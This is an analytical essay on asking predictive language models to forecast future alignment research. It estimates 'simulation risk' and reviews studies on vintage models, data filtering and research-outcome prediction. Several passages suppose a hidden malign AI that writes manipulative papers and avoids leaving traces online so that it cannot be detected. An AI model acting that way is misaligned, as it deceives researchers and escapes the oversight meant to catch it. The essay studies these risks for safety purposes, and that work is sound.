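The sooner someone expects AI to arrive, the more simulation risk they should accept, from almost none if they are sure of 2050 to almost any if they are sure of 2027. Most people are unsure, and their forecasts can be very lopsided. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives three forecasts, one from each person, of when AI would replace human programmers at a leading AI company. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would happen before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would happen after October 2070.

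The highest acceptable risk depends a lot on the slow futures. Suppose the three rows have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. Without a prediction, alignment comes first 21% of the time, almost entirely because of the 2050 row. Saving 10 years raises the chance to 52%, so the highest acceptable risk is 60%, not 98%. A dangerous query could ruin the slow futures, in which humans had plenty of time and were most likely to succeed without it.

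The table also assumes that a good enough predictor exists today. If one arrives only a few months before the dangerous AI, people may not have time to read its research, check it and put it into practice.

A deliberate slowdown would give researchers the same extra time. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen et al., 2026) recommends a plan in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In this model, a 10-year delay raises the chance of success in the 2030 row from 2% to 50%, the same as 10 years of predicted research, and carries no simulation risk. But governments have to agree to a delay, whereas a single company could run a prediction.

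### Only the text carries over

The best research plan to carry out may not be the best one to predict, because the people in the imagined world only need to write the answer down.

For example, suppose alignment researchers who stay inside the AI companies have a 10% chance of finding a solution and a 50% chance of getting the companies to use it. If they left to work in seclusion, their chance of finding a solution would rise to 30%, but they would lose nearly all their influence. In reality, staying is clearly better, because it has a 5% chance of success and leaving has almost none.

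The second plan is better to predict. If n is 0.9, the chance that humans wrote the paper rises from 47% to 73%. The real researchers never left, so they still have an even chance of getting the solution used. Their overall chance of success is about 36% with the second plan and 24% with the first. (The original formula leaves out this final step, since it assumes that a human-written solution guarantees success.)

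Some achievements can't be delivered as text. A model could predict a history in which governments agreed to a ten-year pause, and might write down everything researchers learned in that decade, but no real government would have agreed to pause. Nor can text deliver the hundreds of good researchers a training programme might produce, or an experienced researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest asking for documents that capture part of this value, such as a manual for an AI policy that worked or a long interview with a great researcher. A campaigner could learn from the manual which arguments persuaded a minister in the predicted history, but would still have to persuade real ministers.

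How much this matters depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If we lack only one difficult theory, a paper could contain most of it. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares alignment to nuclear and air safety, where engineers keep finding gaps and adding precautions. Much of that work is specific to a particular machine. People could learn from a predicted survey which tests to run, but they would still have to run them on the AI they had built.

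### An approved answer can be wrong

Lucassen and Hubinger suggest asking for a paper that several named researchers have approved with high confidence. They expect little danger from using such a paper if humans wrote it. This is the most questionable assumption in the model, because researchers can agree on something false.

*How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even 300 years of theorising about superintelligent AI would very likely end in a wrong answer, because nobody could safely test the theory on a real one. Its example is astronomy, where scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth, until evidence such as the moons Galileo saw orbiting Jupiter changed their minds. Researchers in an AI-free world would have the same problem even if they had decades to think,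 because that world by design has no advanced AI to experiment on.

To include honest mistakes, let r be the chance that researchers approve a correct solution and w the chance that they approve a wrong one. The chance of getting a correct paper by predicting is

nr / (n(r + w) + 1 − n)

If r and w are both 10% and n is 0.99, the paper is correct about 48% of the time, wrong because of an honest mistake about 48% of the time, and the work of a hidden AI about 5% of the time. The original formula gave a 91% chance of success. Predicting can't succeed more often than approved papers are correct, however high n is. If researchers approve 30 wrong solutions for every correct one, the limit is about 3%.

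Predicting can still be better than carrying out the plan, since real researchers would make the same mistakes. But they would have more chances to notice them, because they can try their ideas on real AI systems as they go. Readers of a predicted paper can do some of this checking afterwards by testing its proposals on weaker models before relying on them. That would help most if the paper only had to explain how to align a slightly more capable model, as Hubinger and colleagues hope, and much less if the proposal had to work the first time on something far more intelligent than its authors.

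### Nobody knows n

Users need only a rough estimate of n to choose between predicting a plan and carrying it out. If the plan has a 1 in 100 chance of success, they only need to be confident that n is above about 0.5. But they need to know n much more precisely to tell how dangerous the prediction is. Predicting this plan succeeds 91% of the time if n is 0.999, 50% if n is 0.99, and 8% if n is 0.9. All three beat the 1% chance from carrying out the plan, but a group with a fair chance of succeeding some other way should probably accept only the first.

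Lucassen and Hubinger list it as an open question whether anyone can safely test the model's starting probability. Users could let the model write without special conditions and count the texts that seem to come from a hidden AI. With n at 0.999, they would expect about one such text in a thousand. They might not recognise it, and on the model's assumptions, reading it would kill them. Users could instead ask the model directly, but a predictive model answers with what some author would write about hidden AIs, which need not match the probability behind its own predictions.

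## Can parallel runs, chained runs or older training data yield more?

If a prediction covers only a short period, people in the imagined world have little time to build a dangerous AI, but also little time for research. Users who want more than a year or two of work could run many short predictions in parallel, feed each prediction into the next, or train the model on older text from a time when advanced AI seemed further away.

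### Many short predictions

Hubinger and colleagues suggest dividing the alignment problem into parts and running a short prediction for each. One prompt might be for research on detecting deception in AI systems, and another for a theory of how goals form during training. Real researchers would then combine the results.

The risks add up, because a single manipulative paper could be enough to cause a disaster. If each run has a 2% simulation risk and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one bad output in 30 runs is

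1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%

To keep the total below 5%, each run's risk would have to be below about 0.17%. If the odds that a malign AI already exists are 1 to 1,000, as in the earlier examples, that alone accounts for more than half of that limit before the prompt mentions anything unusual.

Splitting the work into shorter runs makes it safer if the yearly risk grows over time, but not if it stays constant. If somebody in the imagined world has the same chance of building a malign AI every year, ten separate one-year runs are as risky as one ten-year run, since both contain ten years in which it could happen. Suppose instead that the chance is 1% in the first imagined year and rises by one percentage point each year. A ten-year run then has a 43% chance of ending in a world with a malign AI. Ten one-year runs, each covering only the first year, have a combined chance of about 10%. In *Strategy For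 Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger therefore recommend fitting as much work as possible into each run and stopping before the yearly risk starts to climb.

The 45% figure also assumes that users know the risk of each run. The runs are independent draws from the model's probabilities, but users don't know them. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that every run has a 20% risk, and a 90% chance that every run has practically none. The average risk per run is still 2%, but the chance of at least one bad output in 30 runs is only about 10%, because almost all the risk comes from the first possibility. At the extreme, if there is a 2% chance that every run is bad and a 98% chance that none is, the chance of at least one bad output is 2% for both one run and 30.

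Lucassen and Hubinger warn that a hidden AI could weaken this correlation. The model learns about the world through the internet, so it would stay uncertain about whether an AI exists if that AI left no traces there. The model might then give every run a 2% risk instead of being confident either way, which would bring back the 45%. They list the strength of the correlation as an open question, and it matters a lot for any plan that needs dozens of runs.

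Parallel runs also can't produce every kind of research. Thirty groups can each look for flaws in a different proposal, but they can't work on thirty steps of a theory at the same time if each step depends on the one before. Suppose a programme has 20 years of tasks that people can do in any order and 10 years of steps that build on each other. Thirty one-year runs could finish all the separate tasks, but only the first year of the sequence.

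Somebody must also divide up the problem before the runs begin. This is easy in a mature field where everyone agrees on the missing pieces, but in alignment, finding the right pieces may be much of the work.

### Feeding one prediction into the next

Chaining runs fails as a way to get sequential research, for a reason Hubinger and colleagues explain. In a chain, the first run predicts a year of papers, users paste them into a second prompt, and the second run predicts what researchers would do next. The second prompt therefore describes a world that already has the papers at the start of the year, as if they had appeared overnight. This is much less likely than the same research appearing over a year.

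Users could give the papers later dates, so that the second run starts where the first ended. But the two runs would then amount to a single two-year prediction, with a second year in which somebody might build a malign AI. The chain can avoid this extra year only if the papers arrive too early to be plausible.

The implausibility grows quickly. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10 chance to each extra year of progress already being in place on the starting date. With starting odds of 1 to 1,000, the simulation risk is 0.1% for the first run, 1% for the second, 9% for the third and 50% for the fourth. The chance that at least one of the four is bad is about 55%, even if nobody could build an AI during the imagined years. By comparison, a single four-year prediction with a 5% yearly risk of such an AI would have a total risk of about 19%.

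Another problem is that the model wrote the papers in the second prompt. If it identifies them as its own output, it might predict its own next words instead of a researcher's. Whatever it wrote would then be a correct prediction, so users couldn't know what to expect. Hubinger and colleagues expect AI companies to fix this problem for their own reasons. They see less commercial pressure to fix a more dangerous version, in which the model predicts that an AI wrote the papers and continues with more AI-written research.

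Researchers could instead publish the first batch of papers and wait for a new model trained on them. The papers would no longer be surprising to that model, but it would probably also learn that a predictive AI had written them. Waiting would use up some of the time the method is supposed to save.

Lucassen and Hubinger leave open how to string runs together without taking on too much risk. Until this is solved, a predictor can only supply a line of research that fits into one run. If users accept the risk of a run covering five imagined years, they can get the first stage of a programme of four successive five-year stages. Real people would have to understand the result and complete the other three stages some other way.

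A chain is safer if the first answer goes to the users and stays out of the second prompt. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking for research on how to condition predictive models, then using it to write a better query about alignment. People are more likely to make progress on this narrower problem than to solve alignment, so reports of success are weaker evidence of a hidden AI. But the model still has to predict a human author for the first query. The predicted researchers might also conclude that they can't find a safe method, and by then a careful company may have used up its lead over its rivals building the predictor.

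### Learning only from the past

Developers may be able to lower the model's starting odds of a hidden AI by training it only on text from before, say, 2018. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the starting odds would then depend on how likely it was that a malign AI existed at that time. If this lowers the odds from 1:1,000 to 1:1,000,000, a prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance has a simulation risk of 0.1% instead of 50%. Text from before 2018 also makes the imagined years safer, because it contains no AI-written breakthroughs and gives less reason to expect advanced AI within a few years.

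A very capable model might still infer that AI was coming. Hubinger and colleagues also mention in a footnote that a model taking its own existence into account might favour histories that lead to its creation.

Asking a current model about an imagined past isn't enough. Training data that runs to 2022 contains plenty of evidence against a nuclear war in 2020, so a model trained on it may discount a report of one. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned about later events, especially when their connection to the question is indirect.

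A model with an early cut-off would have less text to learn from, and the researchers it predicts would start further behind. If the alignment field grows by 20% a year, as in the earlier estimate, the work done by the end of 2018 was about 23% of the total by the end of 2026, so the imagined researchers would need eight years to catch up with the real ones. They would also start without experience of the large language models that people now need to align. Users could put the missing papers in the prompt, but then years of research would again appear overnight in the imagined world.

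Hindsight can help, because in 2026 we can see which of the research directions open to people in 2018 went well. Lucassen and Hubinger suggest looking for a choice that could easily have gone the other way. For example, the field may have pursued one approach for accidental reasons and failed, when another would have worked. If the field had a 1 in 5 chance of choosing the better approach, a prompt that includes this choice multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by 5, compared with 100 for a prompt that includes a solution with a 1 in 100 chance. The choice alone may be enough for the model to produce the solution.

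The tactic still adds some risk, because an idea that seems obvious now may have been very unlikely in 2018. It can also produce only a limited amount of new research, because we are usually most confident that an approach would have worked when somebody has since tried it, and then we already have many of the results.

### What vintage models can do

A *vintage language model* learns only from text written before a chosen date. Many experiments with these models use a date about a century ago or earlier. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mostly English writing from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They chose that cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright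 in the United States.

They also trained a modern twin on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better overall, but the gap shrank by about half when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

Part of the remaining gap may come from poor scans. In separate experiments, models trained on old texts transcribed by conventional scanning software were 30% as efficient as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Poor scans would not affect a model with a 2018 cut-off, since most of its text would have been digital from the start.

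*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced another vintage model, TypewriterLM, trained on about two and a half passes through 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. The table shows some scores from the paper's comparison. ARC consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Guessing gives about 25% on each test.

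| Model | Text ends | Parameters | ARC, easier questions | ARC, harder questions | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% | 32% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% | 36% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 28% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% | 66% |

The largest vintage model is about as good as GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, and well behind a modern model less than a third of its size. Some of the gap between vintage and modern models is due to the style of the test questions. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of HellaSwag in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, which narrowed the modern model's lead from 30 points to 14.

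Vintage models have so far shown little ability to anticipate later discoveries. Levine and colleagues would like to test whether these models can arrive at inventions such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. They started with a simpler measure, which was how improbable short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were under talkie. The improbability rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. New vocabulary may account for some of the rise.

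They also tested whether vintage models could learn to program in Python, a language from the 1990s, after seeing a few examples. The models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most impressive case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoding function, which only required changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger vintage models did better, though progress was slow.

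*GPT-1905* is a small vintage model whose training text ends just before Einstein published special relativity. That text includes Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, one of Einstein's starting points. The model is probably too small to repeat Einstein's discovery. GPT-1900, which has the same number of parameters, did no better than guessing on the harder school science questions.

A fair test of discovery needs a model that has never seen the answer, because a modern model might appear to do better as a result of having read about the discovery. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted existing theory. Three of the five cases came from the history of science. The model was right 87% of the time when the prompt used the original names, but only 48%,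 no better than guessing, when the names were disguised. It always got relativity right, because the formula revealed the answer.

Even vintage models may have seen some text from after their cutoff. When asked who was president in 1936, an early version of talkie with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. The larger version also had some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced some leaks in TypewriterLM's data to long-running journals that the library had dated by their first issue. A few leaked pages about ChatGPT could similarly distort predictions of alignment research, because a capable model might infer from them that powerful AI exists.

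### A more recent cut-off

Avoiding advanced AI doesn't require going back to 1930, so these results probably overstate the loss from using older training data. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text in date order, and saved a copy after each year's text from 2013 to 2024.

The 2024 copy averaged 58% on seven tests of common sense and language understanding. Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of the same size that learned from text without a date limit, averaged 69%. Kelly and colleagues think most of the gap comes from the scale of training, not the date limit. This comparison isn't enough to confirm that, because the two models differ in more than the order of their data. Gemma led by one percentage point on everyday physical reasoning, but by 27 points on the easier ARC questions,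 which test school science. School science is closer to research than common sense is, so the average gap of 11 points may understate the loss in predicting research.

The tests also used the 2024 copy, whose data includes two years of ChatGPT. A copy from 2018 would be more useful for predicting an AI-free world, but it would have been trained on much less of the trillion tokens. Developers could make up for this by collecting more old text. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues suggested using the data then available to build a dataset large and rich enough to train competitive models well into the future. The collection that Kelly and colleagues drew on has 15 trillion tokens of English web text from 2013 to 2025. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think would be enough for a model about as capable as the original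 ChatGPT.

### Removing text about AI

Another option is to keep recent text but remove whatever makes a hidden AI seem likely. Lucassen and Hubinger expected this to make the model less capable. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of capability while studying a different question, whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly.

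Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they used a list of terms to find and remove documents about AI, along with stories about hostile machines and other evil non-human characters. This removed about 9% of the text, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. The filtered model averaged 48% on seven tests of ability, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one. Scores for general knowledge and school mathematics were the same. The largest drop, from 33% to 28%, was on a test of how well models handle individual letters. They trained only one model of each kind, so a one-point difference could be due to chance.

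Filtering also changed the model's predictions about how AI behaves. When it had to choose what an AI assistant would do in a difficult situation, the unfiltered model picked the harmful option 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Adding stories about well-behaved AI to the unfiltered text reduced the figure to 9%. These results suggest that developers can influence a model's predictions about AI through its training text. But the probability a model assigns to a hidden malign AI determines the simulation risk, and nobody has measured whether filtering lowers that probability.

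The filter targeted text about AI, so it would have kept an AI-written gardening article, and the model could have learned from it that machines write articles. Removing text about AI causes a more basic problem for alignment research, because alignment researchers build on papers that discuss hostile and deceptive AI. A model that has never read those papers will be bad at predicting what comes next in the field. If developers keep the papers and remove only news of AI's recent progress, the model will still learn that researchers take hidden malign AI seriously.

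Ordinary tests may also miss some of the damage. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied facts that appear exactly once in a model's training data. If a dataset contains many such facts, there are probably many more true facts of the same kind that it doesn't contain. A model whose probabilities match its data should therefore give more weight to statements it hasn't seen, some of which will be discoveries. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected share of a model's output that consists of discoveries is at most

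β × (m + calibration error + sampling error)

where m is the number of facts that appear once divided by the number of training documents, and β is the highest probability that any plausible but unsettled statement is true.

To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues varied m while training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. They counted a discovery when a model produced exactly the right answer from a test set made after its knowledge cutoff. Having more facts that appeared only once led to more discoveries in both fields and both model families tested.

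Tice and colleagues replaced deleted text with repeats, which turns some of these rare facts into repeated ones. The filtered model might therefore lose more of its ability to predict new research than the one-point drop suggests. No experiment has tested this on alignment research, which has no answer key comparable to a list of chemical formulas. Rare facts also lead to more false statements, so a model that makes more discoveries may need more checking.

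### Would larger models lose as much?

Small models are a reasonable guide to whether filtering destroys basic language skills, and it evidently does not. They are much less useful for judging how filtering affects research, because a model that barely beats guessing on school science can't write a good alignment paper with or without text from after 2018. Removing that text therefore has no measurable effect on its papers.

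The loss could grow with model size, because bigger models need more text and the supply from before any given date is fixed. Developers can repeat old documents or transcribe them better, but they can't get more news from 2018. Tice and colleagues also left out the reinforcement learning that companies now use to improve reasoning, so their result doesn't show whether a filtered model would gain as much from it as an unfiltered one.

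Leaks are likely to become a bigger problem too. Luo and colleagues expect it to be harder to keep later information out as the datasets grow, and a more capable model can infer more from whatever remains. Further training can also add leaks. Levine and colleagues used two of Anthropic's Claude models to help train talkie to hold conversations, and the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles afterwards. If a current AI helps train a predictor of an AI-free world, the predicted researchers may write like that AI.

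A past-only predictor would also need its own pre-training, so developers could no longer reuse the computation behind their main model. The method used by Kelly and colleagues suggests a way to reuse some of it. A company could train its main model in date order, save a copy when the text reached 2018, and then continue training the original. The copy would require almost no extra computation, but it would have had only part of the training, and the company would have to accept any harm that date order did to its main model's performance.

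## Can today's models predict research that nobody has done yet?

To continue a prompt that ends with the title "Overview of Alignment Research, 2027–2037", a model needs three abilities. It must treat the invented articles as news from a real world, not as fiction. It must predict what the researchers in that world would think of. And it must predict how their experiments would turn out, since much of alignment research consists of training AI models and measuring what they do. A model could have one ability without the others. For example, it could predict which experiment a researcher would run but get the result wrong.

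### A real future or a present-day story?

All of a model's training text comes from before some date, say the end of 2026. Some pages claim to be from 2037, but people wrote them before then as fiction, forecasts or jokes. A model that has learned this pattern may well continue a paper dated 2037 with what an author in 2026 would make up. The paper might read well, but it would contain only ideas that somebody could have had in 2026.

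A model doesn't have to treat future dates this way, because a page dated 2037 could be genuine. The model can't be certain when the collection of its training text stopped, and a company might later train it on newer text. Even so, Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2023 that models mostly described an altered present. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the real present, even when they asked for an authentic text from the future. They also weakly suspected that it took articles with future dates for fiction, but its judgements of such articles were erratic. They had planned to include an example of a future date getting a more serious attempt at solving alignment, but dropped it after further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

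Hubinger and colleagues have no general preference between predicting the future and predicting an altered present. Predicting the present avoids whatever strange AI systems the coming years may bring. But a model limited to describing the present can produce only research that people could plausibly have done by now, even if it is capable of much more. Asking it for a complete solution raises the simulation risk.

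A more recent test uses verb tenses. If a model treats 2040 as the present, it should continue the words "In 2035 there" with "was" rather than "will". *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) looked for the year at which a model switches from the past tense to the present or future. In 13 models with only pre-training, the switch came on average within about 10 months of the end of the training data. The researchers then told other models that the current year was different, trying every year from 1900 to 2250.

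The researchers trained a model with a billion parameters to use such instructions, and it named the right year 94.6% of the time. But its verbs changed tense at the right year only 1.7% of the time, and the switch always fell between 2019 and 2030, whatever year it had been given. So a model can give the year as 2150 and still write as if it were 2023. The best of the other models, Qwen3.5-27B, switched at the right year 53% of the time, and none of the rest reached 40%. Larger models were not reliably better, since the version of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters switched at the right year only 1% of the time.

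These models are all far smaller than the leading ones, and a prompt full of dated news articles gives a model stronger evidence of the date than one sentence stating the year. But *Chronologic* (2026), which tested older periods, also found that models struggle to write text that could have come from a given time. Qwen2.5-72B was off by 84 years on average, while talkie, the vintage model trained on text from before 1931, was off by 13. Qwen scored more than twice as high on knowledge of the past, so its larger error didn't come from a lack of facts about the period.

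Further training on period text made a smaller Qwen model much better at recognising authentic answers. Nobody can do the same for an imagined 2037, because no text from it exists. The problem might still be smaller for predicted research than these scores suggest, because a paper from 2037 can sound like one from 2026 without much harm, as long as its ideas are new.

### Putting dates in the training data

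Hubinger and colleagues suggest two ways to make a model predict the real future. One is to train it on text in date order, so that it always predicts text newer than anything it has seen. But they point out that if the text has no large gaps, the model is only trained to predict a short time ahead. A model that can reliably predict the next minute could in principle repeat this until it reached 2037, but it might not be able to jump there directly.

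The other way is to label every training document with its date and web address. Users could then ask for a page with the Alignment Forum's address and a date in 2037. The developer would have to keep false labels out of the training data so that the model learns to rely on the labels. False labels in prompts should do no harm, because the model learns to predict the pages the developer collects, not the prompts users write. If the labels appear at random points in the training documents, users can also stop the model halfway through an answer and have it fill in the label. A date in 2026 or the address of a fiction website would show that the prompt had failed.

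Labels may even reduce the amount of text a model needs for training. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for topic or quality made no difference. The follow-up *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores also sped up training, but that combining them with web addresses brought no further gain. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes leaving out the labels for the last 10% of training so that the model also works without them. Someone building a predictor would probably want to keep the labels to the end. These experiments measured how fast models learn and did not test whether a future date in the label produces a better prediction.

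Using both remedies together may not work, according to Zhao and Zhu's *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026). They invented 25,000 people and wrote records of their lives from 2000 to 2024, including changes of employer. Many records began with the year, as in "In 2010". They trained some models on the records in date order and others on them in random order. The models trained in random order could identify a person's employer in any of the years tested. Those trained in date order did well only on the years they had trained on most recently, and made little use of the date in the question.

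The reason is that a date is worth learning only if it improves the model's predictions. For a fact V (such as an employer), a year Y and a person I, the most that the date can improve them is

lowest loss without the date − lowest loss with the date = MI(V; Y | I)

where loss measures prediction error, and MI is the mutual information, or how much the year reveals about the fact once we know the person. In date order, the records that a model sees around the same time nearly all give the same employer for each person, so this quantity is close to zero. In random order, a job from 2003 can appear right next to one from 2021, and the model needs the year to tell which is correct.

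If large models learn the same way, one trained in date order might ignore a label that says 2037, while one trained in random order would use the label but would not be trained to predict later text from earlier text. This is far from certain, because the largest model tested had 682 million parameters and the questions only covered years in the training data. Real web pages also discuss the past much more than these records did, so a model trained on them in date order would benefit more from learning what dates mean.

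### What would researchers think of?

The best evidence on predicting researchers' ideas comes from *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 53,000 AI papers that appeared between October 2024 and September 2025. A model was given the titles and abstracts of the few earlier papers that had most influenced each one, and it predicted the new paper's title and abstract. Another AI model scored how similar the prediction was to the real paper, from 1 to 10. The scoring model's rankings agreed with those of human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

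| Prediction | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same broad field | 1.3 |
| One of the influential earlier papers, copied | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5 with the authors' previous papers | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 able to search the earlier literature | 5.9 |
| The real paper in other words | 10 |

On this scale, the best system covered just over a quarter of the distance between copying an old paper and restating the right one. Some individual predictions came much closer. One real paper describes a direction in a model's internal activity that shows when a question has no answer in the given text. GPT-5, using only literature from before October 2024, predicted a paper called "Answerability Directions" with nearly the same idea, which scored 9 for its similarity to the real paper. The predicted abstract also reported that the method reduced false answers, but nobody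 had run that experiment, and the score doesn't measure whether predicted findings are true.

The test also supplies the earlier papers that a team will combine, which reveals much of what the team will do. Nobody has this information about a paper from an imagined 2037. When Ajith and colleagues gave systems only the authors and asked which papers those authors would build on, just 6–7% of the top guesses were right. A model that had to predict both the sources and the idea would presumably score well below 5.9.

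The best models in this test are also more than a year old. Newer ones would probably do better, though not necessarily by much. GPT-5.2 scored no higher than GPT-5, even though its training data overlapped with the test period.

Naming a particular researcher in the prompt might improve the research a model produces, but giving GPT-5 the authors' previous papers raised its score by only 0.08 points. The influential papers may already have contained most of the useful information in the authors' history. Half of the authors also had nine or fewer previous papers, so the gain might be larger for a famous researcher who has written a hundred. But published papers leave out most false starts and discarded ideas. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that predicts the view from a camera above a researcher's desk, which would require training data of that kind. A model trained on ordinary text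 may learn a researcher's style and favourite topics without learning how that person comes up with new ideas.

Predictions of a whole field may also become repetitive over time. Ajith and colleagues simulated a year of AI research by having software choose teams and sources day by day, while GPT-5 wrote the titles and abstracts. Later simulated papers could build on earlier ones. The simulated papers were less varied than the real ones from that year, and they grew more similar to earlier simulated papers over time. The software's choices of teams and sources were more varied than in reality, so they didn't cause the repetition. Over ten simulated years, a model with this tendency might produce a large literature with few separate ideas.

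### How would their experiments turn out?

A model can't predict an experimental paper from its author's habits alone, because the paper also depends on the experiment's results. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about human behaviour in general, and find it implausible that a very capable model would simulate the writer of a text without the writer's surroundings, though it might represent distant events in less detail. For an alignment researcher, those surroundings include the AI models on the laboratory's computers.

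In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can predict which of two ideas works better, for example two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. They took the pairs from conference papers and removed the results. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs and combined it with a search tool for earlier papers. This system chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. GPT-4.1 without the extra training got about 51%, and OpenAI's o3, a model built for reasoning, did no better than chance.

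Wen and colleagues also compared the system with 25 human experts on 45 pairs about language models, with alignment as one of the five topics. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 49% of the pairs, compared with 64% for the system. When they picked out the best expert on each topic afterwards, using the same answers, those experts still averaged only 60%. So these results are hard to predict, and the system is better than the experts but still not reliable.

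A model can seem to predict results it has already seen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's training data can extend a few months past the date its developer gives. Wen and colleagues therefore added 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each testing. The system got 21 of the 33 right (64%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

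*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar results from a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the main scores from both studies.

| Test | Best score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 1,585 pairs from conference papers | 77% | 51% for GPT-4.1 without extra training |
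| 45 pairs about language models | 64% | 49% for groups of five experts |
| 33 pairs with unpublished ideas | 64% | 50% for a coin |
| 869 pairs from language-processing rankings | 77% | 61% for GPT-5 |
| 705 pairs from other fields, 2024 or later | 49% | 46% for GPT-5 |

In both studies, models judged each pair of ideas in both orders and had to be right both times. A model that guesses afresh each time would score 25%, not 50%, so the 49% in the last row is above chance, though well below 77%. The 869 pairs were not really a test of predicting the future, because the model had trained on other ideas from the same years. The last row is closer to what the proposal needs, since both the period and the subjects were new, but it also includes pairs in which the two ideas performed almost equally well.

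A research survey has to explain its results as well as predict which ideas will do better. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before choosing, its accuracy was only 48%. Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model that reached 71% with written reasoning, but one version that scored this well learned to give very poor reasons. It would prefer an idea for being "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates.

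General forecasting allows a comparison with more skilled humans. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites scores from 2024 of 0.096 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional record), 0.121 for the general public and about 0.122 for the best language models. The models got that score when they were shown other people's forecasts, and scored 0.136 without them. These are old models, so the scores are useful mainly as history. Only a year earlier, GPT-4 did not do significantly better in a tournament than it would have by answering 50% every time.

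### Experience matters more than reasoning

The most detailed recent test is by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They gathered 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models, which had used about 172,000 hours of computing on advanced chips. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, predicted how much each proposed change would help. The researchers scored how well its ranking of the changes matched the real one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

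Claude averaged 0.51 across five kinds of research when it had only a description of the setting and the proposed change, and 0.77 when it also had records of earlier experiments in the same setting. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one of these settings, and the weakest model with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest one without them (0.62). More reasoning made much less difference than records did. Going from low to maximum effort raised Claude's score from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at low effort raised it to 0.89.

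Records from other settings also helped Claude, though less. In five similar setups for pre-training small models, they raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73. Claude sometimes needed no records. In one experiment, it correctly predicted that changing a training technique called Muon in a model that already used it would make the model worse, and it was almost exactly right about how much. A simple method that looked up similar experiments predicted an improvement, because Muon had usually helped elsewhere.

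This is encouraging for short-range predictions. Users can include real experimental records in the prompt, and as long as these date from before the imagined disaster, they don't make the imagined world less plausible the way predicted papers from a previous run do. But the records would become less relevant with each imagined year, because researchers in 2035 would rely mostly on experiments from the early 2030s, which the predictor could only guess at.

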